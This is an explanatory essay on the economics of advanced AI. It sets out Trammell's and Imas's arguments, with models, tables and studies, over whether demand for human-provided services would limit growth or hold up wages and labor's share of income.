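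GDP and well-being move together in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. Trammell (2026) explains in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that this happens if everyone has the same tastes and divides their budget the same way however rich they are. The model's CES utility function assumes both. An 8-fold ceiling on GDP in the model therefore means that more machine-made goods can't make people much better off. Under more realistic tastes, a low growth rate might only mean that people have shifted their spending to something whose output grows slowly.

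Human services could have this effect. Trammell points out that a government could remove the limit they place on GDP by banning human labor. Spending would return to machine-made goods and measured growth would explode, but people would lose something they want.

He gives about a one-in-three chance that some good in fixed supply permanently holds GDP back before growth has risen more than tenfold. He lists "the human touch" as one of six candidates, along with natural resources and historical artifacts, but doesn't give it a separate probability. Allowing for other obstacles, he puts the chance that growth ever exceeds ten times today's rate at about one half. Erdil and Besiroglu also think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work, but their doubts come mostly from other obstacles, such as regulation.

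## Whether demand for human work would hold up wages

Even if demand for human work doesn't cap growth, it could affect the absolute wage (what an hour of work can buy), labor's share of income, and the pay of typical workers compared with that of a few stars.

Suppose an economy's income grows from 100 to 1,000 with the same number of workers, and total pay rises from 60 to 200. The labor share falls from 60%, roughly its level today, to 20%, but average pay more than triples. Now suppose the most popular 1% of workers, such as singers and athletes, earn 150 of the 200. The other 99% share the remaining 50, so if everyone earned the same at the start, their pay has fallen by about a sixth.

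A falling labor share matters even when wages rise, because the rest of the income goes to people who own capital. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel point out that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. They argue that the labor share will fall to zero once machines can fully replace workers. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht objects that the share could fall from 60% to 30% far more easily than to zero. He says zero requires either that human work becomes worthless or that capital grows forever, faster than wages can follow.

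In the simplest models, wages rise because people keep a comparative advantage in something. In his Forethought essay, Trammell compares human workers to Italians, who earn more than they would if they were the only people on Earth, even though everyone else together earns far more.

But comparative advantage only supports wages if firms gain from hiring people. In Patel's June 2026 conversation, *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, he suggested that firms will organize production around AI workers that think thousands of times faster than people. Trammell agreed that adding a human might then slow production or lower the quality of the whole product, so a firm could turn down human labor even if it were free. Wages would then depend on buyers who want a person to do the work, and could fall to zero if those buyers lost interest.

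### How a mild preference could raise labor's share

Trammell shows that labor could keep a large share of income even if people care much more about other things. He supposes that satisfaction, u, depends on the amounts of machine-made goods, K, and human-intrinsic goods, L:

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L).

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human-intrinsic goods at most 1, so people could live well with no human service at all. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to what one more unit adds to satisfaction, which is 10e^−K for machine-made goods and e^−L for human-intrinsic ones. Multiplying each price by its quantity gives labor's share of spending:

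Le^−L / (Le^−L + 10Ke^−K).

With L fixed at 1, the results are:

| Machine-made goods (K) | Labor's share of spending | Price of a unit of human work, in machine-made goods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 52% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 99% | 810 |

Raising K from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.07 units of satisfaction, so the price of machine-made goods falls sharply. People then spend 99% of their budgets on services that provide about 6% of their satisfaction. If workers who lost other jobs doubled the supply of human work, its price at K = 10 would drop from 810 to about 300, still far above its starting level.

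Human work is also a luxury in this example. At K = 5, someone with less than about 38% of the average budget buys none of it, while a very rich person spends around five-sixths of their budget on it.

Labor's share approaches 100% because there is a ceiling on what machine-made goods can offer. A ceiling other than 10 would eventually have the same effect. But if satisfaction rose with the logarithm of K, which has no ceiling, each doubling of K would halve the price and labor's share would stay constant.

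### Imas's relational sector

Imas expects spending to move toward what he calls the relational sector, which is close to Trammell's category of human-intrinsic goods. Imas includes teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers and hospitality staff in this sector, as well as artists. His main argument is that cheap machine-made goods will make people richer, and that richer people want different things. He relies less on the Baumol effect, which works through relative prices.

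For this, Imas cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021). *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* examines how employment moved between agriculture, manufacturing and services in 39 countries after the Second World War. Imas quotes its finding that rising incomes explain over 75% of the change, with relative prices explaining the rest. That figure comes from a 2019 revision of the working paper. The 2020 draft lowers it to 73%, and the published abstract says only "the bulk". An earlier study by Timo Boppart, using American data, found the two effects roughly equal.

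In data on American households, Comin and colleagues find that when an average household's total spending rises by 10%, it spends about 12% more on services but only 4% more on farm products. This is good evidence that services are luxuries, but weak evidence about demand for human providers, because services include phone contracts and streaming as well as nursing.

Their estimates also matter for Epoch AI's calculation because they concern consumers. The estimates of σ between the three sectors are 0.57 across countries and 0.26 among American households, while Erdil and Besiroglu assumed 0.7. If 10% of goods were human-only and workers could move freely, output could rise about 210-fold with a σ of 0.57 and 22-fold with 0.26, compared with 2,150-fold with 0.7. However, σ between human-intrinsic goods and everything else may be quite different.

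Imas also points to American household spending in 2022. The richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much wider for in-person dining, entertainment and education.

Hubmer (2023) provides more detailed evidence in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*. He calculated the share of the price of each of several hundred goods and services that goes to pay, including pay at suppliers. Richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labor-intensive goods, so economic growth should raise the labor share if nothing else changes. But a labor-intensive good need not be human-intrinsic. Legal paperwork, for example, takes many hours of work, but most clients would happily let a machine do it.

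Imas has another reason to think that demand for human work won't run out. People want some things more when others can't have them, and this desire is hard to satisfy because it depends on comparison. In experiments he ran with Kristof Madarasz, people offered roughly twice as much for a product after learning that others, chosen at random, wouldn't be able to get it. His art-print experiment suggests that human-made goods benefit more from exclusivity than AI-made ones do.

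Trammell replies that people who want status can compete over any scarce good, such as a famous building or a beach. They can also compete by owning productive assets, which he thinks is partly why Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos founded rocket companies. That kind of competition would raise spending on capital.

Despite this evidence, Imas argues only that the labor share will remain substantial, and he accepts that it may shrink. He limits the claim to rich countries, where buyers could afford more human services. Countries that make commodities for rich ones could lose their customers to machines.

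### New goods

Trammell expects human-intrinsic goods to slow the fall in the labor share but not reverse it, partly because inventors keep finding new things for machines to make. In 1940, Coca-Cola Original made up more than half of American soda sales by value. Its share is now under 20%, even though the company could always limit supply to keep the price up. As people spent more on soda, other firms had more reason to develop alternatives, and many drinkers were happy to switch.

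He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 making the argument for human work. They could have predicted that the share of spending on songs would approach 100%, because people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, while a song would always take a singer's time. A thousand years later, that share is still close to zero because people spend their money on new goods such as cars and smartphones.

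To represent this, Trammell lets the ceiling on machine-made satisfaction change. If the ceiling is N, then

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^−L).

With N = 10, K = 10 and L = 1, labor receives 9% of spending. (K = 10 here corresponds to K = 1 in the table because the units differ.) If K grows tenfold, labor's share rises to 99% if N stays the same but falls to 1% if N also grows tenfold. To hold the share at 9%, N would have to triple as K first grows tenfold, then grow almost sixfold as K grows tenfold again. New goods would therefore have to arrive nearly as fast as production grows, which is a demanding condition, though Trammell expects AI to do much of the inventing.

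Hubmer's findings suggest that technology has lowered labor's share of American income by more than rising incomes have raised it. The 2018 version of his paper reports that the labor share fell by 6.6 percentage points between 1950 and 2007. In his model, rising incomes alone would have raised it by 7.7 points, but firms' substitution of capital for labor lowered it by 11.6. The two effects roughly cancelled out until the early 1980s, when equipment prices began to fall faster.

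Trammell takes this as evidence that new uses for capital can outweigh a taste for labor, while Imas takes it as evidence that spending can shift toward labor-intensive goods even as the labor share falls. Both are right, but Trammell's point matters more for predicting the labor share. Imas told Patel that the labor share might not have fallen, because work by Atkinson finds no decline when the accounting rules stay the same.

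On the historical examples, Imas agrees that factories destroyed many craft jobs, but says this happened when most households were too poor to turn down a cheap machine-made shirt. Once commodities are cheap enough, he expects people to spend the savings on human work, and he points to the handmade clothes and art that billionaires buy today.

In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell replied that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human-made goods since the Dark Ages. Societies have since become hundreds of times richer, but they spend almost nothing on human performers. Today's billionaires can only buy what exists today, so their spending is a poor guide to how people would spend in a much richer future. Similarly, the spending of someone with 40 times the average income in medieval England would have been a poor guide to how an American with $40,000 spends money in 2026.

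That reply is a strong argument against using rich households as a forecast, but it is less convincing about care and teaching, which employ far more people than performance does. Trammell's own essay names haircuts, nursing and teaching as the main exceptions to the rule that people find substitutes for whatever is scarce. He attributes these exceptions to a lack of machines that could do the work. If he is right, the growth of those jobs isn't evidence that people prefer human workers, or that patients and parents would accept machines.

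Imas's and Trammell's views moved closer together in their conversation with Patel. Imas granted that the labor share would go to zero if the variety of machine-made goods grew fast enough and the variety of human services did not. Trammell still expected spending on human-intrinsic work to stay small, but said "it could go either way". Imas thinks the outcome depends on whether people are valued only as a means to an end, as horses were for transport, or whether replacing the person makes the service itself less valuable.

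### Time

Better machine-made goods could also reduce the value of human services directly, because people have only so many hours in which to enjoy either. Trammell changes the utility function to

u = (1 − L)N(1 − e^−K) + L,

where L is now the fraction of a person's time spent on human-intrinsic goods and N is the quality of machine-made ones. Moving a little time toward human services changes satisfaction at the rate

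1 − N(1 − e^−K).

With N = 2 and K = 0.5, this comes to about 0.21, so people spend all their time on human services. With K = 1, it is −0.26, so they wouldn't spend any time on human services even if the services were free, and the people providing them would earn nothing.

Trammell says rich passengers who prefer Waymo wouldn't take an Uber even if it were free, because the ride would use up the same time. Appetite and physical stamina set similar limits. A meal cooked by a human takes the place of one that a machine might have made tastier and healthier.

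In the formula, people switch completely because every hour of human company is equally valuable. If the first hour with a friend or therapist each week is worth much more than the twentieth, people would cut back but not stop entirely. Human-provided goods and services also don't always take more of the buyer's time. Parents pay for childcare partly to free up time, and a handmade coat takes no longer to wear than a factory-made one. The argument therefore works best for entertainment, where buyers mostly give up time rather than money.

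Imas accepts that time limits how far demand for human services can grow, but thinks demand can grow a lot before it reaches that limit. He also doubts that people will lose their taste for human company. He suggested to Patel that people who prefer human company are more likely to find partners and have children, so evolution might strengthen the preference. Patel replied that this depends on how people reproduce in the future.

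### Other scarce goods and patient savers

Other things would be scarce besides human work. Trammell lists minerals, natural beaches, uncongested roads and flight paths, patented products, and inventions too new for mass production. Spending on any of these, or on contest goods such as weapons, could divert income from workers. Mining already makes up 1.2% of American GDP. Imas agrees in a footnote that land, energy and computing power may take a great deal of income, and claims only that human work can remain substantial alongside them.

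Imas has a weaker answer to the possibility that a few people will always want more capital. Trammell explained to Patel that such people would save more than everyone else and eventually own most of the wealth, so their spending would determine the labor share. Imas objected that rich industrialists have usually bought things or built libraries in the end, and that lower returns would encourage spending. But when Patel and Trammell pointed out that a handful of exceptions might be enough, Imas said he had "nothing to say about that".

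In the past, heirs and foundations eventually spent most large fortunes. If owners could live much longer, or bind their heirs to keep saving, this limit on accumulation would weaken. That could seriously erode labor's share of income, but it wouldn't necessarily lower wages, because savers could accumulate more machines without making anyone else less willing to pay a nurse.

### Which jobs count

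Much of the disagreement is over how many jobs are human-intrinsic. Trammell measures the category by arts, entertainment and recreation, which make up 1.1% of American GDP and pay less than 0.6% of GDP in wages. Imas includes education, care, hospitality, therapy and various local services, which he says employ nearly 50 million Americans. That is around three in ten jobs. If these jobs paid the average wage, their wages would make up nearly a fifth of national income, roughly thirty times the wages in Trammell's category.

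The true figure probably lies well between the two. Many parents would object to a school without teachers, but plenty of restaurant customers already order from a screen. Hospitality and childcare also pay less than average.

Which jobs consumers want humans to do affects typical pay as well as the labor share. If they mainly valued human performance, a few stars might earn enormous sums and everyone else very little, because a singer can reach millions of listeners through recordings and broadcasts. Demand for human care would spread income across many more workers, since a nurse can look after only a few patients at once.

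Imas told Patel that ballerinas are a misleading example, because in an ordinary job people may want a human for only one part of the work. Patients might let machines handle a doctor's insurance forms and calls to drug companies but want a person to deliver the diagnosis and offer support. He proposed asking people how much they would pay for a fully automated service and for the same service with one human task left in, and said that nobody had the data yet. Even those answers wouldn't show how many doctors would have work. A doctor who only delivers diagnoses could see far more patients in a day, so employment would fall unless people used much more medical care or wanted much longer visits.
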